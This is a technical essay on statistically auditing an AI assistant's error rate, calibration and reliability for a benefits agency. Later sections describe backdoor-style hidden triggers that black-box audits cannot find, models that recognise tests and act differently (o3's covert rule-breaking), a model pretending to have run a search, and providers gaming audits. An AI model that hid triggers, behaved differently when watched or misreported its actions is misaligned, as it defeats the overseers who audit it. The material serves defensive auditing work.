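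These theorems only partly apply to stated confidence. A model that answers in whole percentages uses at most 101 values, and Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the expected calibration error (ECE) of a score with few values is testable. The auditor would still need enough graded answers at every value, which is a reason to use fewer values.

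### Certifying ten bins

The simplest solution is to group answers into ten bins by stated confidence and make claims about each bin. Gupta and colleagues show that an auditor can put valid intervals around the accuracy in every bin at once, whatever the distribution of the data. These claims cover only averages within bins, so overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin can still cancel out.

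Suppose the auditor wants the accuracy in each of ten bins to within 5 points, with 95% confidence that all ten intervals are right. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy of n independent answers misses the true accuracy by t or more:

> P(miss by t or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the ten bins gives each bin 0.5%. Setting t to 0.05 and solving for n gives ln(400)/0.005, or 1,199 marked answers per bin. All ten bins together require 11,990 marked answers, which take about 1,000 hours of a caseworker's time, 19 times as long as the 630-answer test of the error rate.

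Hoeffding's inequality requires more answers than necessary where accuracy is high, because it allows for the worst case of 50%. In a bin where the assistant is right about 97% of the time, the exact Clopper-Pearson limits bound the error rate just as tightly with far fewer answers. With seven errors in 233 answers, the upper bound on the bin's error rate is less than 5 percentage points above the measured 3%, even after splitting the allowed chance of a wrong bound among ten bins.

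Most of a good assistant's answers will probably fall in the top bin, with hardly any in the others. For about $4,800, the auditor can first collect stated confidence on all 80,000 logged questions, then draw answers to mark from each bin separately. Gupta and colleagues suggest setting the boundaries so that each bin holds about the same number of answers. This requires only the stated confidences, so caseworkers don't have to mark any answers before the boundaries are set. Answers that all state exactly 99% have to stay in one bin, though, even if that makes it larger than the others.

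The results are useful even if the assistant fails the calibration test. If answers in the 90–100% bin are right only 83% of the time, the agency can relabel that bin as 83%. The relabelled score is approximately calibrated for the tested population, and the intervals show how far off it might be.

### Distance to calibration

Some measures, such as the distance to calibration, don't use fixed bins. This distance is the smallest average change to the confidence numbers that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example of 200 answers, the auditor could calibrate both groups by raising the confidence of ten right answers from 85% to 95% and lowering that of ten wrong answers from 95% to 85%. This changes 20 of the 200 confidence numbers by 10 points each, an average of one point across all the answers, so the distance is at most one point.

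Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, estimate this distance through the smooth calibration error. For each answer, take y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and v as its confidence. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of

> |average of (y − v) × w(v)|

over all weighting functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than v does. The speed limit is what makes the measure testable. Without it, w could jump between −1 and 1 to match the sign of every gap, and the formula would give the ECE. With the limit, answers with similar confidence get similar weights, so the chance result of one answer can't count for much by itself. In the example, the weights at 85% and 95% can differ by at most 0.1, and the smooth calibration error is half a point. It is always between half the distance and twice the distance.

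The number of marked answers needed to tell a perfectly calibrated model from one at a distance of e from calibration grows as 1/e². For two alternative measures, Hu and colleagues prove that the number must grow at least as fast as about 1/e^2.5. One is a binned error averaged over randomly placed bins, and the other is the convolved ECE, which blurs the confidence numbers with random noise. Tightening the tolerance from 10 percentage points to one would multiply the sample by 100 under the first rate and by about 316 under the second. The alternatives are harder to test because they can assign a large error to a model that alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence at neighbouring confidence values, a pattern that barely shows in a sample.

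The difference also appeared in simulations. Hu and colleagues built an artificial model with a true distance of 0.01 and looked for the tightest of five tolerances that it usually passed. With 1,025 answers, that tolerance was 0.01 using the smooth calibration error and 0.05 using the convolved ECE. The theorem doesn't give the constant in front of 1/e², so an auditor would have to set the sample size by simulation.

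### What a pass means

A pass means the distance is below a stated tolerance. It can't show that calibration is perfect, because no test can reliably detect a distance much smaller than 1/√n from n answers. With 1,000 answers, 1/√n is about 3 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues define a successful test as one that gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time, which is normal in theoretical computer science but far too weak for a certificate. The auditor can reduce the chance of error by repeating the test on fresh samples and taking a majority vote, but this requires several times as much marking.

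*T-Cal* suggests that if a test finds no significant miscalibration, people may treat the model as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That may be fine for research, but a certifier should start by assuming that the distance exceeds the tolerance, as with the error rate.

A small distance from calibration also doesn't protect people who act on the stated confidence, as Rossellini and colleagues argue with an example similar to this one. The assistant with the 200 answers is only one point from calibration, but an agency that sent every answer below 90% confidence to caseworkers would have them check the answers that are right 95% of the time and would publish the ones that are right 85% of the time. Rossellini and colleagues propose measuring the cutoff calibration error. For any range of confidence, multiply the average gap between confidence and accuracy by the share of answers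 in that range; the error is the largest result across all ranges. It is 5 points here. If this error is small, taking the stated confidence at face value is nearly as good as any other rule that trusts higher confidence more.

The measure is testable in principle, but the guarantee is loose. Rossellini and colleagues prove a formula by which measuring it to within 5 points at 95% confidence would take about 202,000 marked answers, more than twice the number of questions in the agency's log. Two papers from 2026 aim to improve on this. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* introduces a testable measure called rankECE, and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* presents the first measure that protects every kind of decision-maker and needs close to the smallest possible sample. For now, the agency could choose bins that match its decisions, such as "below 90%"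 and "90% or above", and certify those two.

### Calibrated and useless

If the assistant is right 97% of the time and attaches "97% confident" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated by every measure above, but the agency can't use those statements to decide which answers to check. A provider who knows the error rate could add the same line to every answer without changing the model.

Compare it with an assistant that is also right 97% of the time but states 99% on nine-tenths of its answers and 79% on the rest, and is calibrated at both levels. Caseworkers who checked only the low-confidence tenth would find 70% of all the mistakes. Two common measures distinguish the assistants:

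| | Always states 97% | States 99% or 79% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right each time. But when mistakes are rare, a useful model and a useless one get similar scores. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that gives every answer the same confidence always gets 0.5.

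Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores the size of the confidence numbers. Adding the same amount to every number would leave AUROC unchanged. For the agency, which mainly has to decide which answers to check, ranking may matter more, since relabelling bins can correct inflated numbers but can't make them separate right answers from wrong ones if they didn't already. The certificate should report both AUROC and calibration.

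### Calibration within groups

An assistant can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one group of users, just as a low average error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. If the assistant always states 97% confidence but gets half of the carers' questions wrong, its confidence is 47 percentage points too high on those questions.

Checking each group separately multiplies the number of bins. Ten bins in each of five groups makes 50 accuracies to estimate, and the same calculation gives 1,521 marked answers per bin, or 76,050 in total. The log contains only about 1,600 questions from carers, too few to fill ten bins of that size. With three bins per group and a margin of 10 points, the auditor needs 320 answers per bin, or 4,800 in total. Marking those would still take 400 hours, so it makes sense to test only the groups where a false sense of certainty would do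 the most harm.

Multicalibration means calibration in every group on a list at the same time. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the data needed to build a multicalibrated predictor with error e grows roughly as 1/e³ when the list of groups may grow as e shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, it grows as about 1/e², the same as for plain calibration. The 1/e³ figure could easily mislead an auditor, who only has to test a predictor that already exists.

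### How well calibrated are current models?

Providers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none in any of them. OpenAI's report on the much older GPT-4 included some and documented that training on human feedback had affected calibration. The way developers score models may make calibration worse, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so reward confident guessing.

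Outside testers have found large differences between closed models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported the stated confidence of 15 of them on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at its low setting, so calibration also depends on the configuration.

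These scores partly reflect accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated that figure as its confidence on every question. It did better, scoring 0.103, so its confidence carried information about which answers were right. The questions were also deliberately odd, and a quarter of them were about facts that only someone who was there could know.

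An average can also hide large errors at particular confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a task of filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one point at the highest confidence level, but by 50 points in its worst bin. For Gemini 3.1, the difference in the worst bin was 75 points.

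*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the most worrying result for the agency, because the task resembles an assistant looking things up in a handbook. Models answered questions about financial documents and stated their confidence. In its top confidence band, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. The answers came from 41 questions asked three times each, and two of the questions turned out to be defective, but neither fact comes close to explaining the gap.

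On a simpler chart-reading test, the same model averaged 97.9% confidence and 97.1% accuracy. Its confidence was nearly the same on both tasks, but its accuracy was 14 points lower on the harder one, so a calibration result from one population of questions may be useless for another. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, and the agency would have to measure those on its own questions. If it found the same pattern as Sánchez did with the documents, relabelling wouldn't help much. All 123 answers from GPT-5.6-sol fell in the top band. Changing that band's label from 98.5% to 83% would make it calibrated, but a caseworker still couldn't use it to choose which answers to check, because every answer would have the same label.

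## Rare failures and differences between testing and real use

A certificate for the log stays true whatever happens later, but the agency will use the assistant on new questions. The agency can foresee and measure some of the ways those questions will differ from the log. Other differences can't be detected from the test questions, and even 10,000 correct answers may be very little evidence that the assistant will be reliable when those differences occur.

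### Correcting for a known change

Suppose the auditor marked 1,000 answers and found 30 wrong, 20 of them among the 100 questions about complicated households and 10 among the other 900. After launch, people in complicated households turn out to like the chatbot, and their share of the questions rises from 10% to 30%. The auditor can correct for this by reweighting. Each marked answer gets a weight equal to how common its kind is in use, divided by how common it was in the test. That is 0.3/0.1, or 3, for complicated households and 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, for everyone else:

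> (20 × 3 + 10 × 0.78) / 1,000 = 6.8%

The assistant hasn't changed, but its error rate is now well over the agency's 5% limit. It would have crossed that limit once more than about 21% of the questions involved complicated households.

Reweighting takes little work, because the agency only has to count the kinds of question in its new traffic and caseworkers don't have to mark any answers again. But it makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 answers about complicated households now carry 30% of the weight and cause nearly all of the uncertainty. The 1,000 reweighted answers give an estimate about as precise as 420 answers drawn directly from the new traffic would.

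The method also assumes that the error rate within each kind of question has stayed the same. If the newcomers have messier circumstances than the complicated households in the log, 6.8% is too low, and the auditor couldn't detect this from the old answers. The auditor also can't reweight a kind of question that never came up in the test, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

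### The B-times bound

Before launch, the agency can't count its future traffic, but it may be willing to put a limit on how far the mix will move. Suppose no question is more than B times as common in use as in testing. Write t(x) for the share of question x in testing, u(x) for its share in use, and r(x) for the chance that the assistant gets it wrong. Then:

> error rate in use = Σ u(x) · r(x) ≤ Σ B · t(x) · r(x) = B × error rate in testing

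With a tested error rate of 1% and B = 5, the error rate in use is at most 5%. It reaches 5% if the assistant fails on exactly one topic, which makes up 1% of the log and grows to 5% of real traffic. So nobody can improve the bound without knowing something about where the errors are.

This guarantee requires a much stricter test. To certify an error rate of at most 5% in use with B = 5, the auditor has to certify at most 1% in testing, which takes 299 answers without an error or 628 with at most two. The second test needs about as much marking as the agency's 630-answer test, but an assistant needs an error rate of around 0.2% to have a good chance (87%) of passing it. The 3% assistant from the earlier examples would have almost no chance, and the bound on its error rate in use would be 15%, which is too high to be useful.

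B depends on what citizens ask, so querying the model more won't reveal it. The agency could estimate B by comparing the log with last year's or by running a small pilot, but a ratio measured over broad topics will tend to be too low. For example, questions from carers might stay at 2% of the total while questions about one carers' supplement rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The ratio for the topic would then be 1, although B is at least 10.

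If a new benefit starts in January, B is infinite, because some questions in use could not have occurred in testing. But if at most 2% of the questions in use are of the new kind, getting every one of them wrong adds at most 2 percentage points to the error rate. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general rule based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to any set of inputs. The error rate can't change by more than that distance. The rule is useful when a small share of questions is new, but it gives a loose bound when the mix of familiar questions changes a lot. For example, if complicated households go from 10% to 30% of questions, the distance is 20 percentage points, so the rule allows a 3% error rate in testing to reach 23% in use, while the B-times bound (with B = 3) allows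 only 9%.

### How large the gap has been in practice

OpenAI has measured the gap between testing and real use for its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, changes in what users were asking caused less error than the other sources did. On their own, these changes would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

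The large errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live product. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues suspect that replaying conversations through a different sampling pipeline caused most such errors, and have since addressed that. This gives the agency good reason to worry about the handbook search tool as well as the questions, because an auditor who tests with a tidy copy of the handbook may be testing under conditions that citizens never get.

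A researcher without the agency's log could use questions from another source. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of them through each of five OpenAI models and compared the results with private production data. Of the predictions, 95% fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate. That's surprisingly good for such old conversations, and it is enough to tell a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations from one that happens once in 100,000. It is too imprecise to check a 5% limit, because an elevenfold margin around 3% runs from 0.3% to 33%. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected to tool use and long tasks than in the rest.

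### Failures that the test almost never triggers

Srivastava's main theorems deal with changes the auditor doesn't know about. The model has a hidden trigger, some property of the input that switches it to worse behaviour. Inputs with the trigger make up a share e of the test population and a much larger share d of real use. On every other input, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. L is the difference in error rate between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. For an auditor who marks m random test answers and then estimates the error rate in use, Srivastava proves that the expected error of the estimate, in the worst case, is at least:

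> (d × L / 4) × (1 − e)ᵐ

The trigger can be an ordinary topic. Suppose a disability supplement starts in January, and the assistant gets every question about it wrong and everything else right, so L = 1. Questions about the supplement made up one in 100,000 of all questions before the change (e = 0.00001) and make up one in ten afterwards (d = 0.1). The auditor marks 10,000 answers. The chance that none of them concerns the supplement is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or 90.5%, so the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points.

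To see why, compare this assistant, which has a 10% error rate in use, with one that also handles the supplement correctly and has a 0% error rate. In 90.5% of tests the two give identical answers, so the auditor has to report the same estimate for both. Any estimate's distances from 0% and 10% add up to at least 10 points, so the error averages at least 5 points across the two assistants. Multiplying by 90.5% gives 4.5 points, twice what the formula gives. Srivastava's proof is sound, but it gives half the error because it counts a mistake only when the estimate is closer to the wrong assistant's error rate.

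If the auditor accepts a probability h of missing the trigger, finding it takes about ln(1/h)/e random queries. With h at 5%, that is almost 300,000 queries, which would take 25,000 hours to mark. (This is the zero-failure rule with the trigger in place of the error.) The B-times bound doesn't help either. Here B is 0.1/0.00001, or 10,000. After 10,000 correct answers, the auditor can certify a tested error rate of at most 0.03%. Multiplying that by B gives a bound of 300%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

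### How far the theorems reach

The barrier depends on the auditor never seeing real use. Once questions about the supplement make up a tenth of actual traffic, a random sample of 29 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample from the old log would need 300,000 for the same chance. The theorem is therefore mostly a reason for caution about certificates issued before launch, and a strong reason to sample live traffic afterwards.

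It also leaves out what the auditor knows about upcoming changes. Anybody who follows benefits policy would hear about a new supplement in advance and could write 50 questions about it in a morning. Those questions wouldn't give an error rate for the whole service, but they would expose the fault. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

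A second theorem covers auditors who choose each query in light of earlier answers. Its bound, (e × L / 4) × (1 − m × e), has e where the first had d. In the example, it comes to about 0.0002 percentage points, which wouldn't matter to the agency. The bound is so small because Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. This ensures that no strategy is better than guessing, but it also makes triggers about as rare in real use as in testing. The theorem shows that clever searching can't reliably find a very rare fault that follows no pattern. It leaves open whether searching can find a fault that is rare in testing and common in use, which is the case an auditor should worry about most.

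Srivastava uses cryptography to construct such a case against an auditor who searches for failures. Every input has two parts, a message and a code. The model contains a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, and it misbehaves only when applying the function to the code yields the message. Somebody in the live system holds the key and attaches a matching code to every message, so d is 1. An auditor without the key would have to guess, and each guess at a code of n bits has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success. No auditor with realistic computing power can tell this model from a safe one.

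The theorem needs the function to stay hidden as well as the key. An auditor who could compute the function could pick any code, work out the matching message, and trigger the fault at once. A simpler trick would defeat most auditors. If the live system added a long secret password to every request and the model misbehaved only when the password was present, nobody would find the fault by guessing either. Both schemes require somebody to mark live traffic deliberately, because citizens typing into a web form won't do it by accident. The result is therefore about dishonest providers, and how much it limits an auditor depends on whether the auditor's questions take the same route as the citizens' requests. An auditor who obtained one complete live request could resend it and watch the model fail.

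### What the white-box theorem adds

Srivastava's last theorem gives the auditor a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the trigger is active. The quality of the probe, γ, is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, as with a judge model. To estimate the error rate in use to within a margin w, with a chance h of missing by more, it is enough to collect this many samples from real use and as many again from the test population:

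> 18 / (γ² × w²) × ln(12 / h)

Even with a perfect probe, a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence requires 39,461 of each. But an auditor with samples from real use can also have caseworkers mark them and average the marks. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 marked answers give the same margin. So the theorem doesn't show that internal access beats queries, because the auditor with internal access also has live data that the query-only auditor was not given.

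The estimator is also biased. For example, a probe might be right 90% of the time on inputs both with and without triggers, in a service where triggers make up 10% of use and cause all the errors. The true error rate is 10%, but Srivastava's formulas converge to 1.2% even with unlimited data from real use. The proof that they are unbiased multiplies two averages by factors that the formulas leave out. The simplest fix is for an auditor to go back to the plain average of the marked answers.

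A probe could still help by scanning all 40,000 questions a month, since it needs no caseworker, and picking out the suspicious ones for marking. But the auditor would have to know how accurate the probe is, which normally means testing it on examples of the trigger, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no examples.

### Why testing can't show ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models. Aviation rules commonly required critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates that if software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, one copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies in parallel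 would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a Bayesian starting point. If an observer begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run without failing for at least as long again is 50%. For the agency, 10,000 correct answers in a row would give an even chance that the next 10,000, about a week's traffic, are all correct too. To be much more confident than that, an observer must already have been confident before the test. In their example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to start out believing that the median is a million hours.

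None of this threatens the agency's 5% claim, which is modest by these standards. As the zero-failure table showed, it would take about three million marked answers to show that the assistant gives disastrous advice less than once in a million answers. But the agency's assistant answers 480,000 questions a year, so a failure that rare would happen only about once every two years. The problem is more serious for a provider whose model answers billions of questions.

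Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested on them quickly. Even extreme reliability can be tested in such systems. One that gets an input once a month, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing. They thought the exception useless for aircraft, whose computers take in data at least ten times a second. They also warned that checking each output often takes longer than producing it.

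Language models partly fit the exception. At the GPT-6 Astra limits and prices given earlier, three million answers would take a little over three hours at the highest tier and cost about $180,000, but they would be hard to check. A judge model that wrongly flags 5% of good answers would raise 150,000 false alarms, and nobody could measure how many one-in-a-million failures it misses without examples of such failures to test it on. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but the doubt was now about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an output was right. They also complained that people had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when their view was that the limit depends on the system and the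 evidence.

That allows some very strict claims about failures that a simple program can reliably recognise. If the agency fears that the assistant will print a bank account number the citizen didn't supply, software can check three million answers almost for free. Finding no such failures would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million for the questions in the log. The claim wouldn't cover failures triggered by questions that aren't in the log.

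### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can use fewer queries by measuring how close the model comes to failing and projecting the trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a fresh answer to it would be bad, instead of just recording whether it produced a bad answer. A query that looks harmless after one try may fail once in 1,000 tries. They then projected how high this probability would get for the worst query in a much larger collection.

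Their method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test and assumes that the tail follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extreme values. Let Q be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under this assumption, −ln(Q) falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q is 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln(Q) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same factor twice more predicts a Q of about 5% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

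Jones and colleagues tested this on queries meant to extract dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. The method can therefore help a developer decide which risks to investigate, but a certificate needs a stated chance of being wrong, which these forecasts don't include.

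The method also assumes that test queries and later ones come from the same population, that the test is large enough to have reached the tail, and that the tail has the assumed shape. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated elicitation probabilities from log-probabilities, which the strongest closed models no longer return. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled at least 100 answers to each query. Generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions would cost the agency about $6,000, but a person or an automated grader would have to check all 100,000 answers.

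*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates small probabilities in stages. The researchers send a batch of random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, and generate variations whose responses are at least as extreme. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes at each of three stages, the final behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through queries alone.

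Those probabilities apply to artificial prompts, which are strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical procedure, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs a failure that comes in degrees, such as the overlong and repetitive responses they studied, which a program can score. An answer about an income limit is usually just right or wrong, so there are no intermediate scores to guide the search.

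### Models that recognise tests

The analysis so far has assumed that the model treats a question the same way whether an auditor or a citizen asks it, but current models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each group of traditional tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

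There is some evidence that models not only recognise tests when asked but also behave differently in them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, now an old model, in tests for covert rule-breaking. When the experimenters removed the model's reasoning about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An ordinary test would have found only the lower rate. An auditor with only query access can't repeat the experiment, because it requires editing the model's hidden reasoning.

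The B-times bound stops working if a model behaves differently when its input contains a clue that it is being tested. Every test input contains the clue. Almost all inputs from citizens lack it, and those inputs never occur in the test, so B is infinite. A larger sample only measures the model's test behaviour more precisely.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concludes that evaluators should always assume that models are aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects black-box results. That seems right for staged scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. It is less convincing for routine benefits questions, where a model has less incentive to act differently and the auditor can remove most of the clues that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness stayed within a factor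 of 2.6 of the rates in live traffic. The agency's auditor should therefore send the logged questions exactly as citizens wrote them, including spelling mistakes, because rewriting them as clean exam questions would make the test easier for the model to recognize.

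## Providers that can recognise a test

The binomial bound, the prediction sets and the calibration tests all describe the answers the auditor received. They apply to citizens only if citizens would get the same answers, or at least answers equally likely to be wrong. Random sampling makes the tested questions resemble the untested ones, but it doesn't ensure that the provider answers both in the same way. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and so may the company that runs it. The company can also use clues beyond the wording of the questions, such as the auditor's account name or a sudden burst of 630 requests. It may not need these clues, because regulators commonly have to announce an audit in advance, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out.

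### Meta and the Japanese regulators

One documented case involves advertisements instead of an AI model. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported it in December 2025 from internal Meta documents, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the report. In 2024, Japanese regulators were checking for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. Japan did not impose the verification rule.

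Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, since users stopped seeing them too. But the regulators were using their searches to judge the whole platform, and Meta had cleaned up the part they searched more thoroughly than the rest. More of the same searches wouldn't have corrected this bias. According to the report as carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta extended the tactic to other countries, using lists of keywords meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also began to rerun its fraud checks on any ad that appeared in a library search, so appearing in a search made an ad more likely to be removed.

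An AI provider could do the same by finding out which questions an auditor tends to ask and fixing its answers to them. It could also give the auditor better answers than it gives everyone else, which Meta did not do.

### How few answers have to change

Much of the research on this problem concerns fairness tests, in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions and the auditor compares the share of positive decisions in two groups. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many decisions a provider must change to pass. Changing one decision moves a group's share by one divided by the size of the group, so the cheapest changes are in the smaller group:

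> changes needed ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × number of test cases in the smaller group

With 400 test cases split evenly between two groups, hiding one percentage point takes two changes (0.01 × 200). If the smaller group has only 40 cases, one change is enough.

An error rate is almost as easy to distort. The agency's 630-answer test allows 22 errors. An assistant that gets 35 answers wrong, or 5.6%, should fail, but it passes if the provider corrects 13 of them, which lowers the measured error rate by about two percentage points. In a test of 59 answers with no errors allowed, correcting a single answer can turn a fail into a pass.

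The agency's provider does have a harder job than one facing a fairness test. A provider only has to know who belongs to which group to narrow a gap between groups, but it has to know which answers are wrong to remove errors. It could hire people to check the answers, but it would be easier to send the auditor's questions to a stronger and more expensive model than the one citizens get. That would correct many of the errors without anyone having to find them.

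### What a flexible model can hide

A provider can also undermine a test without giving any false answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that declares what type of model it uses and answers truthfully. After the audit, it may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could detect a changed answer by asking again. The auditor tries to pick questions whose answers rule out any switch that would change the gap between the groups by much.

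They prove that clever picking is useless if the type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. In that case, the gap after the switch could lie anywhere in a range of this width:

> 2 − (s₁ + s₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor has asked about. The gap can run from −1 to +1, so the width is 2 before the auditor asks anything, and it is still 1.8 after the auditor has asked about 10% of each group. The width depends only on how many questions the auditor asks in each group, so choosing them at random works as well as any other method. The same reasoning applies to an error rate. If the auditor asks 630 of the 80,000 logged questions, the assistant answers them all correctly, and the provider may then change its answers to the rest, the error rate over the log could be anything from 0% to 99.2%.

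Few models can produce every possible pattern, but the paper extends the result to models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers exactly and still follow a chosen pattern elsewhere. In experiments with four families of small models on three datasets, the more flexible models allowed more manipulation. Choosing the settings that allowed the most manipulation usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The most accurate settings were mostly easy to audit, though, so a provider of such models that chose settings only for accuracy would seldom cause this problem by accident.

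The theorem assumes that the provider answers truthfully during the test, so it doesn't cover the cheating that should worry the agency most. It also assumes that the provider repeats those answers exactly afterwards, which is hard to enforce on a language model whose answers vary from one try to the next. The results cover only yes-or-no decisions about two groups. They show that no set of questions, however well chosen, can keep the estimate valid whatever the provider does after the test, but they don't weaken a random sample's estimate of the model as it was on the day of the test.

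### Check questions

To catch a provider that alters its answers during a test, Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper mixes in check questions, often called canaries. For these, the auditor already knows what the unaltered answer should be, for instance from asking through the public service. If the test produces a different answer to any of them, the auditor has detected the manipulation. With n questions in the test, m altered answers and k check questions, the chance of detection is:

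> 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

The factor q is the chance that the provider can't tell a check question from the others. If q is 1 and the provider alters two answers out of 400, the auditor has only about a 22% chance of detecting it with 50 check questions. To reach 95%, the auditor would need to know the ordinary answers to 311 of the 400 questions (an exact count, since the formula is only approximate when checks make up so much of the test). The agency's provider has to alter more answers, 13 out of 630, so 50 check questions give the agency a 65% chance of detection and 144 give 95%. If q falls to 0.8, the agency needs 180 check questions to reach 95%.

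The formula assumes that the provider is as likely to alter the answer to a check question as the answer to any other. But a provider that wants to hide errors gains only by altering wrong answers. An auditor who picks easy, clear-cut check questions may therefore never catch it, because the assistant gets those questions right without any alteration.

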